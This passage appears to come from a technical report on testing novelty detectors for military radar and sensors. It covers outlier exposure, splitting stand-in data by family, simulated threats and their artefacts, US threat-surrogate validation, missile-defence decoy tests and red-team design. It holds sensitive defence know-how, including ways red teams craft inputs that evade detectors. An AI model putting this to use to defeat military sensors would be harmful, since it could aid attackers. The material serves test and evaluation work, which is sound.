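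*Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) reports mixed results for a new variant of outlier exposure, using 100 ImageNet classes as normal data and 800 others as outliers. Compared with ordinary outlier exposure, the variant improved FPR95 from 69.2 to 63.6 per cent but worsened AUROC from 0.858 to 0.808. A unit with a fixed false-alarm rate cannot tell from either number which detector to buy.

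In *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lunardi, Shrestha and Andreoni (2026) studied time series, which are closer to radar pulses than photographs are. They criticise tests that withhold classes from a single dataset because these assume identical sensing conditions for normal data and novelties. In their own tests across single-variable datasets, adding outliers to the training data of an already strong detector raised its AUROC on near novelties by only 0.002, from 0.939 to 0.941.

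### Adversarial outliers for radar images

The military version of the method is adversarial outlier exposure, the technique with which Inkawhich and colleagues nearly doubled detection performance in some settings. It changes each outlier during training to make the classifier's task harder. In the usual form of adversarial training, the software works out which small changes to the pixels would make the classifier most confident, applies them within a fixed limit, and then trains the classifier to be unsure about the altered image. In symbols, the outlier term becomes

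λ × max H(U; p(x′ + δ)), with the maximum taken over all changes δ no larger than ε

Training on an ordinary outlier soon stops improving the classifier, because the classifier already assigns it low confidence. The altered outlier is harder to recognize as an outlier, so training on it keeps the classifier from relying on a cue that changing a few pixels could reverse.

Inkawhich and colleagues tested the method on SAMPLE, a dataset that *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* describes as containing measured images of ten MSTAR vehicle types and carefully simulated versions of them. They examined how detection changed with the granularity of the novelties, meaning how finely they differed from the known targets. The method did especially well when the classifier had trained only on simulated images. This is a common military situation, since an armed force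 may have a computer model of an enemy vehicle but no radar images of it. Inkawhich and colleagues also report that the method gave better classification than several other advanced training methods.

The improvement in classification is somewhat surprising, because Li and colleagues found that ordinary outlier exposure cut accuracy on known classes by more than 10 per cent in changed conditions. The adversarial changes or the comparison methods may explain the difference, so a buyer should measure accuracy under extended conditions instead of relying on either result. In Inkawhich's later radar experiments, ordinary outlier exposure had little effect on accuracy. With 25 labelled images for each of the ten types, accuracy fell from 90.6 to 89.3 per cent, and with five it rose slightly.

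In those experiments, though, outlier exposure greatly improved detection of random noise but hardly improved detection of withheld vehicles. A supplier who says that outlier exposure doubled detection should therefore also give a figure for novelties that are close to the normal data and come from a different source than the outliers.

### Training outliers that hide other novelties

Training on stand-ins can also make detection worse. *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection* (Ye, Chen and Zheng, 2021) showed this with measurements of mobile-phone frequencies. The normal data came from ordinary use, and the anomalies were four kinds of misuse: two narrowband signals, and a wideband signal received with and without an obstacle in the way. One detector trained on normal data alone and scored each signal by its distance from a central point in feature space. A second version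 also trained on 2,000 examples of one kind of misuse and learned to push them away from the centre. Ye and colleagues set each detector's threshold to flag 5 per cent of normal signals.

| Test signal | Trained on normal data only | Also trained on 10 ms narrowband | Also trained on unobstructed wideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowband, 10 ms | 3% | 99% | 6% |
| Narrowband, 5 ms | 2% | 93% | 3% |
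| Wideband, obstructed | 99% | 38% | 100% |
| Wideband, unobstructed | 99% | 50% | 100% |

Training on one narrowband signal made the detector excellent at finding the other, but it then missed half or more of the wideband signals, which it had caught almost perfectly before. Mean detection across the four kinds of signal still rose from 51 to 70 per cent, so a supplier could honestly report an improvement without revealing the loss.

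A small calculation shows how such a loss can happen. Suppose each signal has two independent measurements, both following N(0,1) on normal data, and the detector scores the distance from zero. Novelty A averages 4 on the first measurement and 0 on the second, and novelty B the reverse. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the detector catches about 87 per cent of each. Suppose a developer then trains it on A. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best detector for A ignores the second measurement. Detection of A rises to 95 per cent, while detection of B falls to 1 per cent, the same as the false-alarm rate. Real training rarely has so extreme an effect, but it tends to shift detection in the same way.

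The harm depended on which anomalies went into training. In a set of clothing images with tops as the normal class, training on shirts as anomalies, which look like tops, cut the detection of boots from 92 to 29 per cent. Training on sneakers, which look quite different from tops, left detection of the other classes about the same or better in this detector. Ye and colleagues suggest that anomalies close to the normal data cause larger changes in the scores. This is a problem for a military developer, because the stand-ins that best resemble a probable new vehicle are close to the normal data. Mixing shirts and sneakers in equal parts removed the harm to boots, but detection of trousers, which resemble neither, fell from 32 to 5 per cent.

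These detectors were trained on one or two narrow kinds of anomaly, whereas outlier exposure normally uses a large and varied collection. The danger should be smaller with such a collection, though Wang and colleagues' results show that some remains. Radar developers also have far fewer outliers to choose from than developers who work with photographs. Inkawhich's outlier set was large, but nine-tenths of it showed ships.

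### Learning the source instead of the novelty

A detector may also learn to recognise where its outliers came from. Normal data and outliers usually come from different sources, and the detector can reduce its training loss by using any difference between those sources, even one unrelated to vehicles. If the outliers are simulated and the normal images measured, the smooth grain of simulated ground is enough to separate them. Hendrycks and colleagues found that, with text, the network could use easy cues unless they first processed the outlier sentences to resemble the normal ones, and that the detectors were weaker without this step.

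In *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), the normal data were red digits and the digit one, so a zero in any colour but red was an anomaly. A classifier trained on normal digits and blue anomalies learned to flag blue and failed on colours it had not seen. In the paper, broad outlier exposure was less prone to this bias than a classifier trained on a narrow set, which supports using varied outliers for training.

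If the tester splits a collection of simulated truck images at random and gives the developer half for training, the detector learns the texture that the simulator gives every image. The test images share that texture, so the detection rate comes out near 100 per cent. Withholding whole vehicle types would not fix this, because new types from the same simulator have the texture too. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which compares detectors for plant diseases, trained one of them on labelled outliers as an extra class and treats the result as a sort of upper bound on what is possible when the developer knows the novelties in advance. The result of a military test with shared outliers should be read the same way, because it is the detection rate for a threat that somebody has already recorded.

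### Splitting the stand-ins by family

The remedy is to divide the stand-ins before anyone trains on them. A family is a group of stand-ins with a common source, such as one vehicle type, one simulator setting or one red-team design. The procedure has six steps:

1. List every family, with its sensor, site, simulator and vehicle model, and check the images for objects that the classifier already knows.
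2. Put families that share any of these into the same group. SAMPLE shows why the vehicle model belongs on the list. Its simulated images are copies of its measured ones, so training on one half and testing on the other would reveal the vehicle.
3. Give one group to the developer for training and another for tuning, and keep a third sealed.
4. Have the developer train two copies of the system that differ only in the outlier term, with λ set to zero in one of them.
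5. Tune each copy on the second group, then freeze it and set its threshold on fresh normal data. The copies need separate thresholds because outlier exposure changes the scores of normal inputs as well.
6. Run both copies once on the sealed group, and report the detection rate for every family, along with classification accuracy and the false-alarm rate.

The rule about running the test once matters because choosing the best of several results overstates the detection rate. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions on the sealed group, each with a true detection rate of 50 per cent, and chance shifts each measured rate by about 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best version will on average appear to detect 59 per cent. Tuning on the test families also inflates the result, so the tuning group has to be separate. Pasarkar and Dieng (2026), in *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution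 Detection*, tuned their detector on normal images and generated noise, so the test novelties did not influence their settings. Their method also needs no training outliers, so a detector of this kind could serve as an additional comparison.

The next table uses invented figures for a developer who trained a detector with simulated trucks as outliers. Both copies of the detector flag 1 per cent of normal measured images.

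| Test images (invented figures) | Flagged without exposure | Flagged with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Other images of the same simulated trucks | 35% | 97% |
| Simulated cranes, same simulator | 33% | 91% |
| Simulated T-72s, same simulator (a known type) | 20% | 86% |
| Measured engineering vehicles, from an exercise | 30% | 36% |
| Measured launchers, from an exercise | 28% | 19% |

A random split would have produced only the top row, and the supplier would have reported 97 per cent. Withholding a vehicle type would have added the second row and changed the conclusion very little. The T-72 results show that the detector is reacting to simulated imagery, because it flags 86 per cent of simulated images of a vehicle it knows. On measured vehicles, exposure helps a little with one family and hurts with the other. A buyer whose claim concerns launchers should prefer the copy trained without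 exposure, provided the drop appears in most launcher types and not just one.

Without the middle column, the buyer would see a 19 per cent detection rate for launchers and might blame the classifier's features. Comparing the two copies shows that the training outliers caused part of the problem, so the developer can try others. The comparison can also help the supplier. If exposure raises detection in most families from several unrelated sources, the classifier has probably learned something general from it, and the buyer has good reason to accept it.

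The developer can't train on any family in the sealed group, which is a serious loss when stand-ins are scarce. A tester with only four independent sources can rotate them, training on two, tuning on one and testing on the fourth, until each has been the test source once. The result measures the developer's training method, averaged over several versions of the detector, and not the version that goes into service. The developer will also want to retrain on everything after the test. That may well produce a better detector, but no untouched stand-ins will remain to test it, so the tester should state in the acceptance report that the measured rates belong to the earlier version. If the programme can spare a source, the tester should keep it out of the rotation and use it only to test the final version.

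Sometimes all the stand-ins fall into a single group, for example because every unusual vehicle stood in the same field in front of the same radar. The tester then has to choose between using them for exposure during training and keeping them for an independent test. Training on them is probably better if intelligence analysts have good reason to expect a threat much like them, but they are more useful in the test if the analysts expect something that nobody has recorded.

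## Simulating unknown threats and crisis conditions

A tester who has divided the recorded stand-ins between training, tuning and the sealed group may have very few left. Simulation can supply more, including vehicles that no friendly radar has imaged and crises that have not happened. But, as with simulated outliers in training, a detector can reach a high detection rate by flagging traces that the simulation software leaves in the data instead of the novelty.

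Testers have four main methods to choose from.

| Method | What the tester varies | What stays fixed | Traces a detector may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-based signatures | Vehicle shape, materials, ground, viewing angle | The simplified physics | Ground that is too smooth, missing echoes |
| Generated outliers | Position in feature space, or the look of an image | Whatever the classifier or generator has learned | Extreme feature values, fine pixel patterns |
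| Inserted targets | The target, its position and its strength | The recorded background | Edges, missing shadows, extra noise |
| Simulated scenarios | Numbers, movement, timing, jamming | Rules of behaviour and the sensor model | Timing and movement that are too regular |

### Computing a radar signature

A physics-based simulator calculates the echo that a radar would receive from a 3D model of a vehicle. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (Camus, Monteux and colleagues, 2026) describes Salsa, a simulator developed by the French company Scalian DS. The vehicle model is a mesh of flat facets, each with its own material. The software traces rays from the radar's direction as they bounce between the vehicle and the ground, treating each surface as a mirror. At the last bounce, it calculates the strength and phase of the wave that returns to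 the radar. It adds up these returns to form an ideal image, then applies the blur and thermal noise of the real radar.

Salsa produced 21,600 images of ten vehicle types in about seven minutes on one graphics card, partly because its fast mode traces rays from only one position. A real SAR image combines hundreds or thousands of pulses from positions along the flight path, so the fast mode leaves out effects that build up during the flight, such as gradual changes in shadow.

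Inkawhich and colleagues tested adversarial outliers on SAMPLE, a set of 1,345 measured images, each paired with a simulated counterpart. Its creators used detailed records of the real vehicles to make each pair match. Camus and colleagues consider this too favourable, because a vehicle in the field may differ a lot from the model on file. SAMPLE also covers only a 70-degree range of directions around each vehicle and one variant of each type. In one earlier experiment, classifiers trained only on its simulated images identified almost 95 per cent of the measured ones. In a slightly less favourable setting, the figure fell to 66 per cent.

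### Measuring the gap to real images

The usual way to measure the synthetic-to-real gap is to train a classifier on simulated images and test it on measured ones. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, networks trained on clean simulated SAMPLE images correctly identified 11 to 26 per cent of vehicles in measured images, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Adding heavy random noise to the training images raised this to between 73 and 92 per cent. The researchers chose the noise level by testing on those same measured images, which is impossible for a vehicle that no radar has imaged. Even with the noise, 50 networks averaged 94 per cent accuracy on clean simulated images and 79 per cent on measured images from the same range of angles.

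The choice of simulator also affects classifier performance. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, gave the same vehicle models and materials to Salsa and to an older program, MOCEM, which searches a model for standard reflecting shapes such as plates and corners. Classifiers trained on MOCEM's images identified 80.6 per cent of measured MSTAR vehicles, those trained on Salsa's identified 86.4 per cent, and those trained on both identified 87.9 per cent. The team found it hard to tell simulated images from measured ones by eye, so an expert's opinion that a simulated launcher looks right is weak evidence of its accuracy.

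In the 2026 study, the team changed only the ground under the simulated vehicles. Accuracy on measured images was 77.9 per cent when the simulation left out bounces between vehicle and ground, 79.4 per cent with perfectly flat ground, and 82.3 to 86.4 per cent across nine kinds of rough ground. The roughness that worked best for MSTAR may not suit another place, because the MSTAR vehicles apparently all stood in one field. Mixing the nine rough grounds during training gave 86.5 per cent, about as good as the best single ground, and did not require knowing which ground was right.

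These figures are for classifiers, and the gap for a detector could be larger or smaller, but they show how much a modelling choice can change the features that many detectors use. A tester should therefore simulate each new vehicle with at least two programs and several kinds of ground, and report the detection rate for each combination. Generating more images with one program cannot replace this, because random error is already small by comparison. With 21,600 independent images and a detection rate of 80 per cent, the random error in that rate is only about 0.3 percentage points, while changing the simulator changed classification accuracy by 5.8 percentage points.

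A blind rehearsal can measure how differently the detector itself performs on simulated and measured images. Camus and colleagues report similar accuracy in a second study, with another radar and other targets, where the team that made the simulated images never saw the measured ones. A tester can adapt this method by withholding a vehicle that the armed force owns. The simulation team receives only what intelligence might provide on an enemy vehicle, such as a few photographs and rough dimensions. If the detector flags 70 per cent of the simulated images and 25 per cent of the measured ones, the tester has a good idea of how far to trust results from the next simulated launcher.

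### Simulating objects that the detector should accept

Every simulator needs a control test with simulated images of known objects, like the T-72s in the outlier-exposure example. The tester makes these images with the same program, ground and sensor settings as the simulated novelties. If the permitted false-alarm rate is 1 per cent, the detector should flag about 1 per cent of the control images.

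The detector in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* failed such a test badly. Its normal data were simulated images with heavy added noise. With all four networks, it flagged clean simulated images of known vehicles more often than measured ones, so removing the noise affected it more than switching from simulated to real radar images. With one network it flagged 1,238 of the 1,345 clean images, which must have included at least 699 of the 806 from which its training images were made. A simulated launcher in that test could therefore have produced a high detection rate even if the detector did not respond to the launcher itself.

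When the control fails, the tester can set a second threshold using simulated known vehicles and check whether the detector separates new vehicles from known ones within the simulation. In the invented example below, scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Simulation adds 3 to every score, and novelty adds 1.

| Images | Mean score | Flagged at 2.33 (set on real images) | Flagged at 5.33 (set on simulated images) |
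|---|---|---|---|
| Real, known vehicles | 0 | 1% | about 0% |
| Simulated, known vehicles | 3 | 75% | 1% |
| Simulated, new vehicles | 4 | 95% | 9% |
| Real, new vehicles | 1 | 9% | about 0% |

The tester would report a detection rate of 95 per cent without the control. The simulated test gives 9 per cent with the second threshold, the same as the rate for real new vehicles at the operational threshold.

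The two figures agree because the example adds the effects, but distance scores combine them differently. If simulation moves an image six units in one direction in feature space and the novelty moves it four units at right angles, the total distance is 7.2, so the novelty adds only 1.2 units instead of four. The second threshold would then make the detector look worse than it is. It is better to reduce the trace by improving the simulated ground or noise until the control rate is close to 1 per cent, and then to test the new vehicles.

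A control rate far below 1 per cent is also a warning. An autoencoder may reconstruct smooth simulated ground more accurately than real ground, which would lower the scores of all simulated images and make the detector miss a simulated novelty that it would catch in the field.

### Generating outliers without physics

Some developers generate outliers from the normal data alone. Virtual Outlier Synthesis, a training method, does this in the classifier's feature space. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each known class, samples many points from it and keeps only the least likely, which lie at the distribution's edge. The network then learns to separate these points from normal ones.

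Points like these are useful for training, but they are a poor test of a detector based on the Mahalanobis distance, because the least likely points of a Gaussian are the ones with the greatest distance. If the features form a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent puts the threshold at a distance of 3.03. If the generator keeps only the least likely point in every thousand, all its outliers lie beyond 3.72, and the detector scores 100 per cent whether or not it could detect a real enemy system. The generator also cannot represent a difference that the features ignore, such as a longer missile tube.

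Krumbiegel and colleagues compared simpler methods on the three toy datasets from *phepy*. Random noise is the easiest source of outliers, but it can land on normal data, and a detector trained on it failed on the ten-dimensional dataset. A more targeted method starts with points that resemble normal ones and shifts each in the direction that most increases a detector's reconstruction error. As a test, this is circular in the same way as the Gaussian example, because it produces inputs that a reconstruction detector scores as anomalous.

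The size of the shift matters too. Small shifts leave many supposed outliers among the normal data, and large ones make them too easy. Krumbiegel and colleagues adjust it during training, bringing the outliers closer until average confidence on normal inputs drops below a set level, such as 0.95, and then backing off. They also give each outlier a weight:

w(x) = 1 − f_normal(x) / max[f_normal(x), f_outlier(x)]

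Here f_normal and f_outlier are the densities of normal data and generated outliers at x. An outlier gets zero weight where normal data are at least as dense as generated outliers, and full weight where there are no normal data. This keeps the detector from learning to reject normal inputs, but it also removes some of the hardest novelties. In the earlier example of the too-regular decoy, normal readings follow N(0,1). If the generator spreads outliers evenly between −10 and 10, every outlier within about 2.04 of zero gets zero weight. The decoy's readings almost always fall in that range, so a detector trained on the weighted outliers never learns to detect anything like it.

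Image generators learn the statistics of a large collection of pictures and produce whole new images with similar statistics. They can vary appearance freely, but they do not calculate how radar waves reflect from a shape, so their images of an unbuilt launcher are extrapolated from the vehicles in their training data. Camus and colleagues describe a related limit. Several teams trained generative networks to make simulated radar images look more realistic, with accuracies of almost 95 per cent, but the networks needed real measurements and could not improve images of vehicle types that were absent from their training. As a control, testers can also have the generator draw known vehicles. If the detector flags those, it is probably reacting to the generator's fine pixel patterns.

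### Inserting targets into recorded backgrounds

Sensor recordings of real terrain contain clutter and sensor faults that are difficult to simulate, so a tester can keep the recording and insert only the novelty. Radar echoes add together as waves, so software that has the strength and phase of each pixel can add a simulated launcher's echo to a recorded field. The tester can then place the same launcher in a hundred fields, or weaken its echo in steps to find where detection fails.

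Inserting a launcher into a recorded radar image of a field does not reproduce the launcher's effects on the ground around it. A real vehicle blocks the radar's view of the ground behind it, so the software has to add a shadow of the right shape. It also has to include the waves that bounce from the vehicle to the ground before they return, because leaving them out lowered classification accuracy by about 8.5 percentage points compared with the best-performing ground in Camus and colleagues' experiment. If the launcher's image comes from another recording, its noise is added to the field's. When the two noises are independent and equal in power, the noise power inside the inserted patch doubles, which may be enough to trigger an alarm.

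Two controls help show whether the detector is reacting to an inserted vehicle or to the editing. In the first, software cuts a known vehicle out of a recording and pastes it back a few metres away in the same field. If the detector flags 1 per cent of the untouched images and 30 per cent of the edited ones, the editing accounts for the difference. In the second, the software inserts a patch of empty ground from elsewhere, which shows whether the edge of the patch alone can raise an alarm.

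### Simulating a crisis

A combat simulator can produce novel patterns of events, which single images cannot show. It moves ships, vehicles and aircraft according to rules, calculates what each sensor would pick up, and outputs detections with times and positions. The tester can make six air-defence radars switch on in the same minute, or jam half the sensors while merchant ships leave a strait. Three crisis conditions, such as jamming, dispersal and sensor damage, give eight combinations when each can be present or absent, and a simulator can run them all many times. This helps the tester find conditions that cause little trouble separately but a lot together.

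The simulation's rules stay fixed while everything else varies, and they reflect what their writers expect an enemy to do. They also tend to produce behaviour that is too regular. If simulated radar crews always start work exactly on the hour and real ones are a few minutes early or late, a detector trained on real recordings may flag every simulated day, even the peaceful ones. Testers can check for this by simulating peaceful days as well. If the detector flags 2 of 365 real days but 60 of 100 simulated peaceful ones, its success on simulated crisis days means very little.

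A stronger check is to recreate an exercise for which recordings exist. The tester enters the actual positions, movements and jamming into the simulator, then compares the simulated false-alarm rate with the recorded one. A large difference shows that the simulator cannot yet predict how a crisis background would affect the threshold. Close agreement is some evidence that it can, but only for backgrounds similar to the one in that exercise.

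Running scenarios at random may never find the rare combination that defeats a detector. Adaptive stress testing, a technique that researchers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance software, searches for it. The tester defines a failure, here a novelty that the detector does not flag, and a probability for each disturbance, such as a burst of noise or a change of course. A learning algorithm then looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances x₁, x₂, …, x_T that ends in failure:

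maximise log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T), subject to a failure

Suppose the noise in each frame follows a standard normal distribution. One miss requires noise of two standard deviations in each of three frames, and another requires five standard deviations in a single frame. Ignoring constants, their log-probabilities are −6 and −12.5, so the search ranks the first as the more probable failure.

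Searching for detector failures in simulation produces a list of weak points, not a detection rate, because the search deliberately selects difficult cases. The results also depend on the assumed probabilities, which are guesswork when an enemy controls the jamming. Traces of simulation in the data can hide real failures. If the detector flags everything simulated, the search finds no failures and the detector seems robust. The search may also find false failures caused by a fault in the simulator, such as a gap in the terrain model where a vehicle disappears. The tester should therefore try to reproduce each important failure with recorded data or a real sensor. A red team also looks for failures and can try ideas that nobody has programmed into the simulator.

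### How the US military checks threat surrogates

Armed forces had to decide when to trust an imitation long before they had novelty detectors. US testers often cannot obtain an enemy missile or radar, so they use a threat surrogate, which is equipment or a model that imitates it. The U.S. Navy's *Validation of Navy Threat Simulators, Targets and Digital Threat Models and Simulations* (2017) sets out a procedure for checking one:

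1. Someone independent of the surrogate's developer leads a team that includes intelligence analysts and testers.
2. The team measures the surrogate and compares it with threat data that an intelligence agency has approved.
3. It writes a report that documents the differences and explains how they could affect a test.
4. The Navy's operational test command reads the report and decides whether to accredit the surrogate, meaning to certify it for a stated use.

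The validation report alone does not authorise anyone to use the surrogate. New intelligence, a modification or a new use can require revalidation. The instruction was due to expire after five years unless the Navy renewed it, but the defence department's later documents still emphasise accreditation for a stated use.

Accreditation is specific to a use because a difference between the surrogate and the real threat may matter in one test and not in another. For example, a surrogate radar that sends the right pulses at a tenth of the real power may still show whether a warning receiver identifies the radar at short range. But a test with it would underestimate the warning distance, because in open air the signal would fall to the receiver's detection limit at about a third of the real distance.

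Novelty detectors need an even stricter comparison. A validation team might reasonably dismiss a slight irregularity in a surrogate's transmitter because it doesn't affect whether a jammer works, but a novelty detector could flag that irregularity and get credit for detecting a new radar. The control test applies to hardware too, so the tester should use the same transmitter to imitate a radar the detector knows.

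The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees this work. Under DOT&E's *Threat Representation*, a guide for test planners, each service compares the threat's attributes with the surrogate's, and DOT&E approves the surrogate through the test plan. For space systems, the guide also lists the options in order of preference: the actual threat, an accredited surrogate, an accredited simulation and, as a last resort, "white cards", which inform participants that an attack has happened. White cards produce no signal, so they can exercise a crew's response to an alarm but cannot test a detector. The guide has probably lapsed, because the US Department of Defense's *Test and Evaluation Master Plans and Test and Evaluation Strategies* (2024) cancelled a later version of the guidebook it belongs to.

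The Threat Resource Activity, a joint office of DOT&E and the Defense Intelligence Agency, does much of the checking. It oversees assessments of how much surrogates may differ from the systems crews would meet in combat. According to DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Threat Resource Activity (TETRA)*, in fiscal 2025 the office supported 14 validation efforts, including work for the F-35 and B-21 aircraft, completed 20 radio-frequency and infrared threat models, and delivered more than 50 detailed models that respond to the system under test. Its database covers about 3,380 threats. The office also helps acquire foreign equipment, which testers can use directly or take apart to build a surrogate. When nobody can get the equipment, the office supplies intelligence data on the threat's characteristics instead.

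Missile-warning sensors, which look for the hot exhaust plume of an approaching missile, are tested with simulated threats on a large scale. DOT&E's *Center for Countermeasures (CCM)*, a report on fiscal 2023, reports more than 20,000 plume signatures that the centre generated for tests, and 14 tests of aircraft and vehicle protection. The centre's equipment includes five mobile simulators that imitate plumes in infrared and ultraviolet light. A towed simulator moves the artificial plume against different backgrounds, a hardware version of inserting a target into a recording. It is designed to reproduce how the plume's brightness changes over time but only approximates its spectrum and shape. A novelty detector that used the spectrum might therefore flag an imitation of a familiar missile as novel. The total of 20,000 also doesn't show how many missile types the signatures represent, which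 matters more than the number of signatures.

### Extrapolating beyond validated conditions

A surrogate may match the threat well in the conditions where the two were compared and poorly in others. The plume models came from a limited number of static firings and live firings at very low angles. In 2023 the centre was developing a simulator to collect signatures at elevations of up to 65 degrees. Until such data exist, a test that simulates a steeply diving missile depends on extrapolation.

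In DOT&E's *Guidance on the Validation of Models and Simulation used in Operational Test* (2016), Michael Gilmore, then the director, wrote that carrying results into a domain with significantly different physical effects, timelines or threats is "extremely dangerous" and likely to produce invalid results. He said programmes without adequate data could stop using the model and consider whether to correct it, collect the missing data, or state clearly which areas lacked validation and consider more live testing. He also objected to accrediting models after someone had judged by eye that simulated and live data were close enough.

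DoD replaced the memo in December 2024 with *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024). The new rules allow more extrapolation. Testers may rely on physical laws to extend results into conditions without live data, if they understand the model's limits and quantify the uncertainty. They may also validate parts of a model separately when they can't validate the whole. However, DoD warns that missing live data may prevent accreditation altogether.

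Two other DoD rules apply well to simulated stand-ins. The first forbids validating a model with the data used to build or fit it. If engineers have adjusted a simulator to reproduce MSTAR images, they must therefore validate it on other images. The second requires separate estimates of random error and constant, systematic error, because only random error shrinks as the number of samples grows. The difference between MOCEM and Salsa is mostly systematic.

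The procedure depends on intelligence about the threat. The Navy's team compares a surrogate with approved threat data, but such data may not exist for a wartime reserve mode that nobody has recorded. A simulated launcher can match every known fact about launchers and still look nothing like the secret launcher it is meant to represent. Physical limits narrow the possibilities but do not determine the launcher's shape or surface.

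A tester can still have a simulation accredited for a narrower use, such as representing tracked launchers 9 to 13 metres long, with unpainted or camouflaged metal surfaces, on dry ground. Engineers can check that the simulation is suitable for this use by simulating launchers their own side owns and comparing the results with measurements. Intelligence analysts have to judge separately whether the secret launcher falls within this range, because accreditation cannot establish that.

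### Decoys known in advance

US missile-defence tests show what can happen when the defender chooses the stand-ins for unknown threats. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system launches a "kill vehicle" that has to pick out a warhead in space from among decoys and rocket parts and collide with it. The task is classification more than novelty detection, but a real attacker could use decoys that the defender has never seen. *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018* (Wright, 2019), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, reviewed all 18 intercept tests in that period.

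Before the intercept tests, the programme flew the sensor past groups of objects in 1997 and 1998. The kill vehicle couldn't distinguish some of the objects from the mock warhead, and according to Wright the later tests left those decoys out. In the first intercept test, in 1999, the decoy was a balloon 2.2 metres wide that appeared about six times as bright as the warhead to the infrared sensor. A test in 2002 used three balloons, but the extra balloons didn't make the warhead harder to identify, because the large one was about three times as bright as the warhead and the two small ones were a third to a half as bright.

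Before each test, the kill vehicle also received data on how the warhead and the other objects should look, and its software searched for the best match. For at least one test in 2001, the organisers seem to have lined up the objects so that the sensor could keep them all in view. In the 2017 test, the warhead spun steadily and gave a constant signal, whereas a tumbling warhead's signal would flicker.

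Many tests produced no evidence about decoys. Two tests in 2006 and 2007 had no decoys, the decoys did not deploy in 2008, and several interceptors failed. Based on Wright's descriptions, only seven of the 18 tests had working decoys and no interceptor failure.

In July 2000 an accident nearly tested the system against a novelty when the decoy balloon did not inflate properly. Ronald Kadish, who directed the programme, said on camera at the time, "The decoy is not going to look exactly like what we expected," and called this an unexpected problem for the system. The kill vehicle then failed to separate from its rocket, so nobody learned how the software would have handled a decoy that did not match its data.

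As Wright acknowledges, the tests were mainly meant to show that an interceptor could hit a warhead at all, and easy decoys suit an early test of guidance. Wright objects to treating those hits as evidence that the system can find a warhead among realistic decoys. This objection is sound on the record up to 2018, because the developer knew every object in advance and had dropped the ones that caused trouble.

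*Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a newer analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that critics have underestimated how hard it is for an attacker to build good decoys. The United States had spent $1.9 billion on its main programme by 1978, about $9.4 billion in 2024 money. The Navy's first package of countermeasures for the Polaris missile would not have worked against the Soviet defence it was meant to defeat, because its jammers and chaff were set for the wrong frequencies and its decoys were too small for Soviet radars to detect. When Soviet engineers tried inflatable decoys against their own experimental defence in 1961, the operators could tell them apart from the warhead.

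CSIS also cites combat in Ukraine, where US-built defences have intercepted Russian missiles that carried countermeasures. This is a good reason to reconsider old assumptions, but the analysis gives no details of the interceptions, such as whether the defenders already had recordings of the decoys. It argues mainly from the history of US, Soviet and British programmes, and does not examine the intercept tests that Wright criticises.

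The two accounts are compatible, because Wright's is about what the tests proved and the CSIS account is about what an enemy can build. The more useful part of the CSIS argument for testing a novelty detector is that an attacker needs realistic flight tests to trust a decoy, and the other side may observe those tests and record the decoy. An enemy therefore has to choose between a well-tested decoy that may no longer be secret and a secret one that may not work. But a decoy that works badly can still be a novelty. The balloon in July 2000 matched the kill vehicle's data less well because it had failed.

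A test organiser can repeat that accident on purpose. The organiser gives the software team data on most of the objects, then adds one, chosen by someone outside the programme, for which the team has no data on appearance. One such object would still be only one example, but it would provide some evidence of how the software handles novelty, which the balloons with known brightness could not.

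## Having a red team build the anomalies

A red team builds or stages anomalies for the test without direction from the detector's developers. Asking an outsider to add one unannounced object is a first step towards using one. Existing datasets contain only what somebody happened to record, and simulators produce only what somebody has modelled. But a red team can take the claim that a detector catches new tracked launchers and look for launchers it might miss.

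It matters that the red team is independent of the detector's designers, because people who design both a detector and its test tend to include the novelties they prepared for. DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), a call for research proposals, listed among the weaknesses of work at the time that the researchers who developed the solutions also created the novelty.

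### Choices in setting up a red team

Sensor engineers know which shapes and materials alter a radar image, so they waste few attempts, but they have often had the same training as the developers. Outsiders waste more attempts but may try something no engineer would consider. An intelligence analyst on the team can rule out designs an enemy could not afford. Nobody on the team should work for the supplier or for an office whose budget depends on the detector passing.

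The enemy a red team represents depends on how much the team knows about the detector. A team given only the written claim represents an enemy who knows that some detector exists, while a team given a working copy represents one who has captured the equipment. A team with a copy can optimise its inputs to evade the detector, so it will usually produce a lower detection rate. The test report should state the team's level of knowledge beside every rate, and officials should not compare rates from teams with different levels of knowledge.

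Budget and time limit what the team can build. In a month, a small workshop can put panels and a dummy missile tube on an old truck, but a new hull takes a factory and perhaps a year. Radar signals are much cheaper, because engineers can program a new waveform into a signal generator they already own. A team may also start from an accredited threat surrogate, although accreditation doesn't make it novel. Every anomaly the team builds needs the usual control recordings of known vehicles or signals, made on the same day with the same equipment.

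Someone other than the developer should hold the anomalies and run the test, but the developer still needs a few examples to check that the software works. *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (2026) describes a dataset of animal images whose makers declared a few of the novelties "known", removed every image containing them from the test set, and used those images for validation instead. A red team could likewise give the developer two or three of its designs and exclude them from the test.

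Several independent teams are better than one large team, because a team's habits affect all the anomalies it builds. Suppose a detector catches half of all red-team anomalies on average, but its rate varies between teams with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. A test with 100 anomalies from one team then has a standard error of about 20 points. Splitting the 100 anomalies equally among five independent teams reduces the standard error to about 10 points. Five teams from one laboratory would improve the estimate much less.

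### SAIL-ON and its types of novelty

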